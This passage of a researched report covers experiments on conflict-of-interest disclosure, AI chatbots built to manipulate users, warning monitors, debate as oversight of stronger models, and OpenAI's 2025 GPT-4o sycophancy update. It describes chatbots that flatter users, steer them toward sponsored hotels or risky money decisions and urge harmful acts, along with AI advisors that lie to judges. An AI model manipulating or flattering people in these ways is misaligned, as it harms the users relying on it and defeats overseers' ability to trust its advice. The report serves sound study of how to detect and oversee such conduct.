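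Disclosure led advisors to raise their suggestions by $4. Clients' guesses were only about $2.50 further from the advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Clients made larger errors and probably earned less, while their advisors probably earned more, though the differences in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

The average guess after disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right only by accident, because people tended to underestimate the jars and the inflated advice pulled the average up. With disclosure, individual guesses were more scattered and the typical client was further off. Clients knew which way the advice was biased but not by how much, and they had little information of their own.

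A second experiment removed some of these problems. Its 261 participants estimated the sale prices of houses, using photographs and detailed descriptions, and each client kept the same advisor for four rounds. Advisors wrote out the disclosure by hand so that clients would notice it. The houses had sold for an average of about $190,000. Advisors paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those who disclosed it $255,000. This time clients discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make their guesses more accurate, but disclosure still affected earnings much as it had before.

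Advisors may exaggerate after a disclosure because they expect clients to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty, since the client has had fair warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments that examined both explanations.

A simpler explanation for clients' failure to discount enough is that people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and others that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too low. The suggested figures strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no detectable difference.

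### Why disclosure can make bad advice harder to refuse

Disclosure can also put pressure on a client who meets the advisor face to face. In experiments that Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain reported in 2013, people chose between two lotteries after hearing from an advisor. One lottery was worth more than twice as much as the other on average, and the choosers could see all the prizes. Most advisors who stood to gain from the worse lottery recommended it. Among choosers, 52% followed the biased recommendation when the advisor didn't disclose this interest and 81% did when the advisor disclosed it, although choosers said they trusted the advice less after disclosure.

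*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes the pressure to comply after a disclosure as the burden of disclosure. A client who has just heard about a commission can't refuse the advice without seeming to call the advisor dishonest, and may also feel mean for costing the advisor money. Here people recognised the problem but complied more, so a survey that asked only about trust would have made the disclosure look like a success.

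An experiment on a ferry found the same effect. A man offered passengers a choice of $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average for answering a short survey. When he made no recommendation, 8% took the ticket, and when he recommended it, 20% did. When he added that he would get a bonus if they took it, 42% did.

The pressure to follow the advice falls if the client hears about the conflict from someone else. In one of the lottery experiments, 84% of people followed the biased advice when the advisor disclosed the conflict in person, but only 52% did when a third party disclosed it. In another, the share who followed it fell from 88% to 50% when people could change their minds after the advisor had left.

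Disclosure can also make an advisor sound more expert. In a randomised experiment, about 450 men watched videos of an actor playing a surgeon, who told them they had prostate cancer and could choose surgery or radiation. When the surgeon said he was biased towards surgery because it was what he knew, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% when he didn't. The men who heard this disclosure also trusted his expertise more.

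In a hospital trial, the Cleveland Clinic tested disclosure without the personal pressure by writing to patients before their appointments about any company that had a financial relationship of $20,000 or more with their doctor. The trial included about 1,900 patients, some of whom received an ordinary appointment letter instead. Afterwards 57% of patients knew about their doctor's ties. But the letter had no detectable effect on trust or on missed appointments, and only 6% of those who remembered it said it had affected their opinion of the doctor. Unchanged trust isn't necessarily a mistake, since many doctors with industry ties may give good advice, but disclosure doesn't protect patients who do nothing with the information.

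AI assistants may create less of this pressure, since few people worry about insulting a chatbot or costing it a bonus. In the bookshop experiment, "Sponsored" labels didn't make the chatbots push harder or readers more willing to buy.

### When does disclosure help?

Disclosure improved advice in several experiments. Cain and Banker report that Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt found less bias when clients received feedback and advisors could build a reputation. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found less bias when clients could punish bad advice, and Sah found less bias in medical settings, where advisors are supposed to put the patient first.

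Cain and Banker doubt that these results apply outside the laboratory. Koch and Schmidt gave advisors a narrow range that contained the true value, and many advisors suggested figures outside it. Feedback then showed clients that the advisor must have lied. In Church and Kuang's experiment, if the client had asked for sanctions, the software penalised bad advice even if the client didn't know it was bad. Some of Sah's medical advisors knew that one option was clearly better for the patient, so they had no excuse for recommending the other.

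Cain helped run the coin-jar experiment, so he has a stake in this dispute, but the objection is a good one for the kind of advice this report covers. Feedback and punishment require an error that someone can identify, and the hotel assistant says nothing false. Many human advisors also believe their own biased advice, so they have no lie to stop telling.

Disclosure may do more good before any advice is given. Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisors who could refuse a conflict of interest often refused it when they would otherwise have to disclose it, because they could then report having none. Competition may have a similar effect. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment, in which advisors had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients.

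### Warnings from a second program

Separate software with no commission at stake could warn an AI assistant's users. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested this in the hotel experiment by placing a cartoon dog beside the chat. A second language model read every exchange, and when it classified a reply as manipulative, the dog barked and the user saw a short prompt to think again.

All 150 participants completed two tasks with the scripted assistant. The first was planning the week in Paris, over 15 turns, and the second was researching the pros and cons of social media for a work presentation, over 13. Each task contained five manipulative turns, one of each of these kinds:

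- flattering the user
- favouring one brand or option
- claiming human memories or sensations
- slipping in a topic that the user had not raised
- encouraging something harmful, such as sharing clients' names in the presentation

GPT-4o chose the exact words, so no two conversations were identical. After each manipulative turn, the participant had to either choose between two options or say yes or no to a suggestion. Participants could flag messages as suspicious at any point.

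| Group (30 people each) | Manipulative turns flagged | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the five tactics beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a manipulative message | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning at the moment of manipulation, which users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| The same warning, but users had to write a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

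The median participant in every group flagged nothing. Going by the averages, a briefing might triple flagging, but the differences between groups could be due to chance (p = 0.059).

Only the dismissable warning reliably reduced the share of steered suggestions that people followed. With 30 people in each group, the reduction could plausibly be from about 8 to 28 percentage points. The groups were too small to show whether requiring a written reply weakened the warning, or whether the two briefings helped.

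Oddly, the dog changed people's choices without making them flag more messages. Perhaps they saw no reason to flag a message when the dog had already barked at it. But people who received the dismissable warning also reported no more manipulation afterwards than people who had received no help (3.1 out of 7, compared with 3.5). They may have followed the dog's hint without forming a view of the assistant. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that such a monitor is a second layer of persuasion, which someone with bad motives could use to steer people.

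### Did the warning improve people's judgment?

The choice of hotel is the best sign that the dismissable warning helped. Half of the people without help (15) chose the more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% (4) of those who received the warning.

The overall figures are harder to interpret. In eight of the ten manipulative turns, participants only accepted or declined a suggestion, and a suggestion that follows a compliment may be sensible. The compliance rate also leaves out choices that followed honest turns. If the barking made people decline suggestions of every kind more often, it would have lowered the rate in the same way. The researchers also counted unanswered questions as resistance, including 54 of the 300 decisions at the end of a task.

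The dog's mistakes make this a real concern. In the group with the dismissable warning, the monitor missed an average of 1.3 of the 10 scripted manipulations and raised an alert on 4.1 of the 18 other turns. That is a hit rate of about 87% and a false-alarm rate of about 23%:

d′ = z(0.87) − z(0.23) ≈ 1.13 + 0.74 ≈ 1.9

The monitor was therefore much worse at detecting manipulation than the two researchers, whose d′ was about 3.2, and roughly one in three of its alerts was counted as false. A few of those alerts may have been justified, because the assistant could be manipulative without being instructed to, but the researchers seldom found this in the neutral turns they read.

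False alerts would be a bigger problem in ordinary use. More than a third of the turns in this experiment were manipulative, and an assistant that was usually honest would give the warning system far more chances to raise a false alert. Research on computer security, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues review, has found that people stop paying attention to repeated warnings, although changing a warning's appearance can slow this.

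### Warnings that reveal the hidden aim

Smith and colleagues found a much larger effect with a more detailed warning. They asked 488 Americans to rate the truth of certain statements from 0 to 100, then had each person ask a chatbot running on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for advice on a related topic. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging people who asked about money towards risky decisions. Each person sent it seven to ten messages.

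About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The other 238 used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, manipulative replies carried a small tag that labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users could click on a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and its aim. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation.

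Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the interface and 3.3 points with it. The interface reduced the movement by about 12 points, give or take about four, after adjusting for differences between topics. People who used the interface also rated the advice as more biased (5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.3) and were less convinced that the chatbot had good intentions (3.5, compared with 5.0).

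Few of the users confronted the chatbot. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 of these users' messages and found no resistance in 40.5%. Another 28.4% disputed what the chatbot had said, but only 4.6% challenged its motives, for example by asking whether it was trying to manipulate the user. People who resisted less tended to change their beliefs more (r = 0.28), perhaps because they already found the chatbot convincing.

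Several differences could explain why this worked when labels in the bookshop barely changed what people bought. The interface showed participants what the chatbot was doing and why, whereas "Sponsored" means only that somebody has paid. The chatbot's aim was also harmful, while a sponsored book could be a good one. The tags may also have shown participants what answer the researchers expected, which matters more when people move a slider than when they choose a book. The experiment tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

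### The interface had the answers

In DISARM, the chatbot wrote a plan before each reply that named the tactic and aim it would use. The interface read this plan, so it did not have to detect anything. A real user has no access to a company's hidden instructions, and a real manipulator would be unlikely to supply them.

Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics and aims from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 of the chatbot's replies, and they compared their labels using a statistic called kappa:

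κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two researchers reached only 0.35 to 0.49. A language model's labels agreed far less with the team's, with a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11. If two people each called half of the replies manipulative, they would agree on 50% by chance, on 68% to 74% with a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, and on 51% to 55% with a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11.

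The two researchers who labelled the hotel conversations agreed much better, with a kappa of 0.78 for whether a turn was manipulative. Their task was easier because the script called for fairly blatant behaviour, such as the lopsided hotel descriptions. Smith and colleagues had made their chatbot subtler after people in early interviews noticed the manipulation unaided.

Low agreement between experts makes it hard to measure how well ordinary users detect manipulation. When a user and an expert disagree about a reply, the user may have missed something, or the expert may have given it a label that another expert would reject. Even a user as perceptive as either researcher would seem to make many mistakes when judged against the other. Using the chatbot's plan as the standard avoids this problem, but the plan records only what the chatbot set out to do, which may differ from what a reader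 could find in the text.

The experiment also can't show whether DISARM improves discernment, because everyone talked to a manipulative chatbot and was right to distrust it. To separate discernment from suspicion, researchers would need to give some people an honest chatbot, with and without false tags, and see whether they also stopped listening.

### Training people to detect lies

Experiments on training include honest speakers as well as liars, so they can measure separately how well people recognise truths and lies. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained and untrained people. Training made people better at recognising lies but not at recognising truths.

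It might seem that trained people had simply become more suspicious, but then their accuracy on truths should have fallen. Suppose training raises accuracy on lies from the usual 47% to 57% and leaves accuracy on truths at 61%. The false-alarm rate stays at 39%, and:

d′ = z(0.57) − z(0.39) = 0.46

That is still low, but it is more than double the usual 0.20, so these trainees are better at telling lies from truths. They are also readier to call a statement a lie, as shown by the fall in their criterion from 0.18 to 0.05. If 70 of 1,000 statements were lies, they would catch seven more of them without the 93 extra false alarms that suspicion alone would cause.

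Training people to look for signs of honesty improved their accuracy on truths but not on lies. Trainees seem to get better at recognising whichever kind of statement the course is about, so a course on manipulation should probably include honest advice as well.

Hauch and colleagues found larger gains from training on what speakers say than from training on body language or tone of voice, or from giving people feedback on their answers. Training on what speakers say suits advice from a chatbot, which has no body language to read. But much of the training on sale is about nonverbal cues. Levine (2018) describes an industry of courses and talks that offer to teach people their secrets.

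These studies concerned lies, and a course on the wording of lies may not help much against a slanted selection of true facts. Trainees also know that they are about to take a test, so a higher score does not show that they will think of deception months later, when a friendly advisor recommends a fund.

### Inoculation against manipulation

Inoculation, named after vaccination, tries to prepare people for manipulation by first exposing them to a weakened form of it. In the online game *Bad News*, for example, players play someone who spreads misinformation, and afterwards they judge tweets that use the same tricks to be less reliable.

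The best evidence suggests that such a result does not reflect general suspicion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis by Almog Simchon and others, who used signal detection theory to combine 33 experiments with 37,075 participants. Inoculation made people better at telling reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything.

In five studies with 7,286 people, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2024 that inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people recognise the technique, but helped them tell true content from false only when combined with a reminder to think about accuracy. Headlines can be emotive or calm whether they are true or false, and so can praise of a hotel.

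Most of this research used posts, headlines and videos, which people can't converse with. The briefings in the hotel experiment are a closer test, with encouraging but uncertain results. Briefed participants flagged more of the manipulative turns and followed fewer of the steers than people without help. However, the published flagging rates don't cover honest turns, so we can't tell whether briefed people got better at telling the two apart.

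### What does general distrust cost?

Disclosure can lead clients to reject good advice. Sah and Feiler (2020) call this overreaction to a disclosed conflict of interest a "disclosure penalty". It does the most harm to advisors who give fair advice despite a conflict, and to their clients. Automated warnings can do similar harm. In a recent study of wearable fact-checkers, cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, mistaken alerts steered people away from accurate information.

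Distrust can also spread to other advisors. Smith and colleagues asked participants about AI assistants in general before the experiment and again after revealing the chatbot's aim. Agreement that such assistants give useful, competent advice fell slightly in both groups. Agreement that they have their users' best interests in mind fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 7 among people who had used DISARM, but hardly changed among the others. Some of this distrust may be justified, but one manipulative chatbot is weak evidence about other assistants.

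The squinting experiments seemed to show that distrust also makes people worse at telling lies from truths, but researchers dispute this. Even if distrust doesn't have that effect, it can make people reject too much good advice. If an assistant slants one suggestion in 20, and a warning makes users refuse 18 more of every 100 suggestions, slanted and honest alike, they will turn down 19 honest suggestions for each slanted one they avoid. That may be worthwhile if the slanted suggestion matters much more than the honest ones, as when it concerns a pension and they concern lunch, but seldom otherwise.

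## Can a lay judge supervise an advisor who knows more?

Distrust does less harm when clients can tell which advice deserves it, but advisors usually know more than their clients. People who train AI systems have the same problem. They reward the answers that human raters prefer, so if raters can't tell whether a convincing answer is true, training favors convincing answers whether or not they are true. Researchers call supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor "scalable oversight". Some of their experiments are also relevant to ordinary advice, because they test whether a person who can't check the facts does better with one advisor or with two who disagree.

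### A story that only the advisor has read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people act as judges, choosing between a right and a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. In "consultancy", the judge talked to one advisor, who had the whole story and was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. In "debate", two advisors had the story and each defended a different answer. Advisors could quote short passages, which the software highlighted so that judges knew they were genuine. Judges had only the advisors' arguments and these quotes to rely on, and before most debates they gave the two answers close to even odds.

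Most of the advisors were student debaters. Judges were right 74% of the time with one human advisor and 84% with two, even though the sessions with two were about a third shorter. A single advisor who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 played the advisors, adding a second one did not help (80% with one, 78% with two), apparently because GPT-4 lied badly. Judges were right 87% of the time when a single GPT-4 advisor argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one.

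*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories and a better AI advisor. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the software used the one that a second model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no advisor, 78% with one, and 88% with two who debated each other. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who only read a transcript.

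In research on lie detection, people's confidence is almost unrelated to their accuracy. In these experiments the two were somewhat related, at least when judges heard both sides. When Khan and colleagues presented debates as transcripts, judges who were at least 75% sure were right 94% of the time. In the earlier experiment, judges who said they were more than 90% sure were overconfident, whether they had heard one advisor or two. Judges who heard a single human advisor were also overconfident at lower levels of confidence.

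### Stronger advisors, and judges with opinions

GPT-4's clumsy lying is probably a poor guide to newer models. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI moved people's views on British policy by about 13 points out of 100, while ordinary people moved them by about 5. A better persuader is likely to be a more dangerous lone advisor, although persuading someone about policy is different from lying about a story. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became less accurate when a single advisor was more persuasive, but more accurate when a pair of debaters was.

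Real clients also have opinions before they ask for advice. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after talking to one or two advisors running on GPT-4o. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two advisors and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one. When participants were right at first and a single advisor argued for the wrong answer, they stayed right only 49.3% of the time.

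A single advisor also left people badly overconfident. The average squared gap between their confidence and the truth was 0.335 with one advisor and 0.231 with two. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would have scored 0.25, which is better than people did with one advisor.

The newest experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Human judges answered questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". About half of them began with a false general belief about their topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single advisor left it roughly unchanged.

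The percentages imply that only about 92 people judged these debates, so the true accuracy rate after debate could plausibly be from 47% to 68%. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but it did not clearly make people more accurate than a coin toss. The nine-point gap between the final scores with two advisors and with one could also be due to chance.

| Experiment | Advisors | Before and after one advisor | Before and after two advisors |
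|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | About 50% → 74% | About 50% → 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | About 50% → 80% | About 50% → 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

The results get worse down the table, but stronger models may not be the main reason. The first two experiments had stories with clear answers, genuine quotations and judges with no prior beliefs, while the last had none of these. Still, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

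Pooling verdicts helped somewhat. Carro and colleagues found that groups of judges who voted after a debate were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before it. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not make them more accurate.

### Why a second advisor helps

A dishonest advisor can leave out the passage that would settle the question. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges with a single advisor had failed to draw out the key evidence in 74% of the cases they got wrong. They could ask whether the story contained any evidence for the other side, but if the advisor offered none, they couldn't tell whether none existed or the advisor was hiding it. An opponent who wants to win has a strong reason to find the passage, just as an assistant working for Hotel B would be quick to mention Hotel A's poor reviews.

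Quotations help because the judge doesn't have to trust the person who produces them. AI judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues took quotations away from the advisors, and they were more accurate with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates two ways a check can fail: it may pass a false claim, or the person may carry it out wrongly. Software that verifies quotations prevents most mistakes in carrying out the check, but a genuine quotation can still mislead when taken out of context.

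Some of the gain may come simply from being able to compare. In the COVID-19 experiment, people with a single advisor rejected about 37% of the wrong positions and 16% of the right ones. That is a d′ of about 0.67, with a strong lean towards belief. Someone who hears two opposed advisors can't believe both, so this lean stops mattering. If they pick whichever advisor seems more convincing, signal detection theory predicts:

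accuracy = Φ(d′ / √2) = Φ(0.67 / 1.41) ≈ 68%

Φ is the inverse of z and converts a z-score back to a proportion. The measured figure was 70.1%. In the 2023 experiment, judges rejected 60% of the dishonest human advisors and, if half of the advisors were honest, about 12% of the honest ones. These rates give a d′ of about 1.4 and a predicted accuracy of 84%, the same as Michael and colleagues found with two advisors.

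On these figures, the debaters' replies to each other may have added little beyond the two opposing cases. The calculation is rough because it treats the judge's impressions of the two advisors as independent, when both depend partly on what the judge already believes. If the impressions are correlated, comparing the two cases would help the judge less, and the replies must have contributed something.

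### When opposition fails

A trick can still sway a judge after an opponent points it out. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device: needless jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy, or an early claim meant to influence how people read the rest. These devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong.

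After giving their verdict, only 30% of people correctly said which side was biased and only 11% named the device, and some of them may have been guessing. Those who identified the biased side had chosen it less often than the others (48% against 63%). Recognising the device may have protected them, or they may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect.

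Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so overall they did little better than guessing. Speaking first may be an advantage, or the culprits in two of the four stories may have been easier to identify. The results can't separate these explanations because the order never changed within a story.

Confirmation bias is another obstacle. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that an AI was right most of the time, then had them question it about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The AI answered about three in four questions correctly. People who first read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading both cases made people more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong.

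Debate needs advisors who gain from exposing each other, and the experimenters guaranteed this by assigning them opposite answers. A traveller can't recreate these conditions by asking the hotel assistant to argue for Hotel B if the assistant earns a commission from Hotel A. The assistant has no reason to argue well for Hotel B, and the traveller might take a weak case as a sign that Hotel B is worse. Using two assistants would be no better if both earn commission from Hotel A.

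Some questions also have no passage that settles them. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, 26% of the debates that judges got wrong involved a right answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations. Michael and colleagues describe a related problem in earlier debates about physics, where a dishonest debater could build an argument with so many steps that the opponent knew it was wrong but couldn't say where. It may be just as hard to settle whether a hotel has a pleasant atmosphere or a fund suits a nervous investor.

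### Advice from several AIs

People who consult several assistants usually get opinions rather than a debate. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested panels of one, three or five AI advisors on 260 people in Japan. Each participant made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether somebody earned more than $50,000, would reoffend, or would want a second date. They answered, read each AI's prediction and reasons, and answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time, while people without advice averaged 64%.

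Three advisors were better than one for incomes (73.7% against 70.6%) and dates (a median of 68% against 64%), but made no clear difference for reoffending. Five did not reliably beat one on any task. If the advisors' mistakes had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But all the advisors had learned from the same 500 examples, so they probably shared many mistakes.

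Agreement within the panel had a large effect on whether people changed their minds. These are the results for incomes with three advisors, in cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's:

| | All three AIs agreed | One AI dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Participant switched when the majority was right | 90% | 46% |
| Participant held firm when the majority was wrong | 21% | 60% |
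| Approximate d′ | 0.5 | 0.2 |

People could barely tell good advice from bad, whether the panel was unanimous or had a single dissenter. Unanimity mostly made them more willing to give in, and a single dissenter made them more willing to stick to their own answer, right or wrong. Following a unanimous panel is often sensible, because advisors with different weaknesses seldom all make the same mistake. It is much less sensible when the advisors share a bias, and people can't tell from the agreement alone whether they do. Some participants said the majority had pressured them, while others described following it as a deliberate strategy.

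Open disagreement didn't necessarily help either. When five advisors split three to two, people were no more accurate after reading the advice than before.

### Judges and ordinary users

Most of the judges who heard a single advisor knew that it might be arguing for a wrong answer, and they knew which question it might be lying about. Their only task was to decide whether to believe it. The traveller bound for Paris has no such warning and doesn't know that only the hotel advice is slanted.

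The warning alone could account for much of the judges' success. The judges who rejected 60% of dishonest human advisors had a d′ of about 1.4. If equally perceptive judges believed that only one advisor in 20 was dishonest, and wanted to be right as often as possible, they would demand much stronger evidence before rejecting anyone and would catch only about 9% of the dishonest advisors. Most users of a well-regarded assistant presumably think dishonesty is even less likely.

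Unlike these judges, users can look things up. Recchia and colleagues tested whether this helps in a second study, in which 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw an AI's answer, knowing that such answers were right most of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They got about 74% of the questions right, when accepting every AI answer would have given them 75%. The research made them more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Hotel ratings are much easier to look up than points of evidence law or Lojban grammar, so a traveller who did check might do better.

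## Can users or lay overseers serve as monitors?

People who can't protect themselves from a slanted advisor might still help protect others by serving as monitors, whose reports a company or regulator uses to catch misbehaving advisors. The company or regulator could collect users' suspicions and investigate the assistants that attract them, or pay people to read conversations and look for manipulation. How reliable a monitor's reports are depends on how common manipulation is and how well the monitor recognises it.

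### How many alarms would be right?

Statisticians call the share of flags that are correct the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = (prevalence × hit rate) / [prevalence × hit rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate]

Prevalence is the share of all messages that are manipulative. Nobody knows what it is for AI assistants, so suppose it is 1%, and that people recognise manipulation as well as the judges in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis recognised lies, with a hit rate of 47% and a false-alarm rate of 39%. Out of 10,000 messages, they would flag 47 of the 100 manipulative ones and 3,861 of the 9,900 honest ones:

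47 / (47 + 3,861) ≈ 1.2%

A message picked at random has a 1% chance of being manipulative, and a flag raises that to only about 1.2%. A flag multiplies the odds of manipulation by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, and that ratio is 1.2 here.

In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 22.3% of users reported bias when an AI chatbot pushed sponsored books, compared with 11.7% of users on the ordinary search page. If 11.7% is the false-alarm rate and 1% of conversations are slanted, 1.9% of reports of bias would be right.

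| Who raises the flag | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flags that are right if 50% of cases are manipulative | If 10% are | If 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges of strangers' lies | 47% | 39% | 55% | 12% | 1.2% |
| Bookshop users, persuasive chatbot | 22.3% | 11.7% | 66% | 17% | 1.9% |
| Bookshop users, chatbot that hid its aim | 14.6% | 11.7% | 56% | 12% | 1.2% |
| People who described an assistant in their own words (Sabour and colleagues) | 14.9% | 1.3% | 92% | 57% | 11% |

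The search page is an imperfect control because it also put sponsored books first, so a fully honest shop might attract fewer complaints. But even if users complained about just 5% of honest conversations, only 4.3% of all complaints would be correct. For half to be correct, users could complain about at most roughly one in 440 honest conversations.

The result in the last row is much better because only one of the 79 people with a neutral assistant mentioned a hidden motive. If a second person had mentioned one, the 11% would have fallen to about 6%.

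Weak flags are still somewhat useful if they take little effort to check. An investigator who read 1,000 conversations that bookshop users had flagged would find about 19 slanted ones, compared with 10 in a random 1,000. The absence of a flag is less informative, since it lowers the chance that a conversation was slanted only from 1% to about 0.9%.

### What many weak reports can reveal

Reports that are nearly worthless one at a time can be valuable together. Suppose a company gives two versions of an assistant to randomly chosen users and asks everyone whether they noticed bias. It doesn't need to know which individual reports are right, only whether one version attracts more of them. The number of users it needs for each version is roughly:

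n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two report rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that does. For the persuasive chatbot and the search page:

n = 7.84 × (0.173 + 0.103) / (0.223 − 0.117)² ≈ 190

The table repeats this calculation for a chatbot that hides its aim and for chatbots that steer only 1% of conversations. The last column uses the neutral chatbot, which 10.7% of users called biased, for comparison.

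| What the slanted version does | Users per version, compared with the search page | Users per version, compared with the neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes products openly in every conversation | 190 | 160 |
| Hides its aim, in every conversation | 2,100 | 1,100 |
| Pushes products openly in 1% of conversations | 1.45 million | 1.1 million |
| Hides its aim, in 1% of conversations | 19 million | 10 million |

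If an advisor steers only one conversation in 100, the difference in report rates is 100 times smaller, and detecting it takes about 10,000 times as many users. Concealment also increases the number of users needed. The bookshop experiment had about 400 people in each version, too few to establish that the chatbot hiding its aim drew more reports than the neutral one.

A large AI company could recruit even 19 million users, but it would have to ask them all. A report button is no substitute, since most participants in the hotel experiment never pressed theirs. The company also needs an honest version for comparison, because if every version favours the same sponsor, the report rates will match however many people answer. A regulator who can't assign users to versions could compare complaints before and after an update, but a news story about advertising in chatbots might also change the rate.

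### When everyone misses the same thing

The calculation assumes that users make their mistakes independently, so that mistakes mostly cancel out in a large group. They won't if something about one version affects all its users. A curt tone, for example, might make everyone slightly more suspicious of an honest assistant. If any two users' reports have a correlation of ρ for this kind of reason, n reports are worth only as much as this many independent ones:

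effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of just 0.01, a million reports provide about as much information as 100. Collecting more reports makes the company more certain that users react differently to the two versions, but it doesn't show that one is manipulative.

Surveying more users doesn't help if none of them notice the manipulation, as when an assistant leaves out a hotel's poor reviews. Flattery can push the results in the wrong direction, because people often prefer a sycophantic assistant to an honest one. A company that relies on approval ratings may become more confident in the worse version as it collects more data.

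OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

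Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they had not been looking for sycophancy in particular, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. No test required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to launch the update despite the expert testers' impressions because users had responded well.

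OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, after monitoring early use and feedback, it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Users therefore failed as monitors before the launch and seem to have helped afterwards. One likely reason for the early failure is that the company learned mostly which answers users preferred, and a person can enjoy an answer without considering whether it is honest. After the launch, far more people could make specific complaints. The problem was also accidental and fairly conspicuous. If the company had deliberately slanted only its hotel advice, the complaints might have been too few to stand out.

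With hindsight, the testers' unease was the best warning. But OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt the same about harmless updates, so we can't calculate how much weight such a warning deserves. The company said its decision was wrong and promised to add tests for sycophancy. It also said it would block a launch if testers' impressions suggested behaviour problems, even when the ratings look good.

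### Why people miss rare targets

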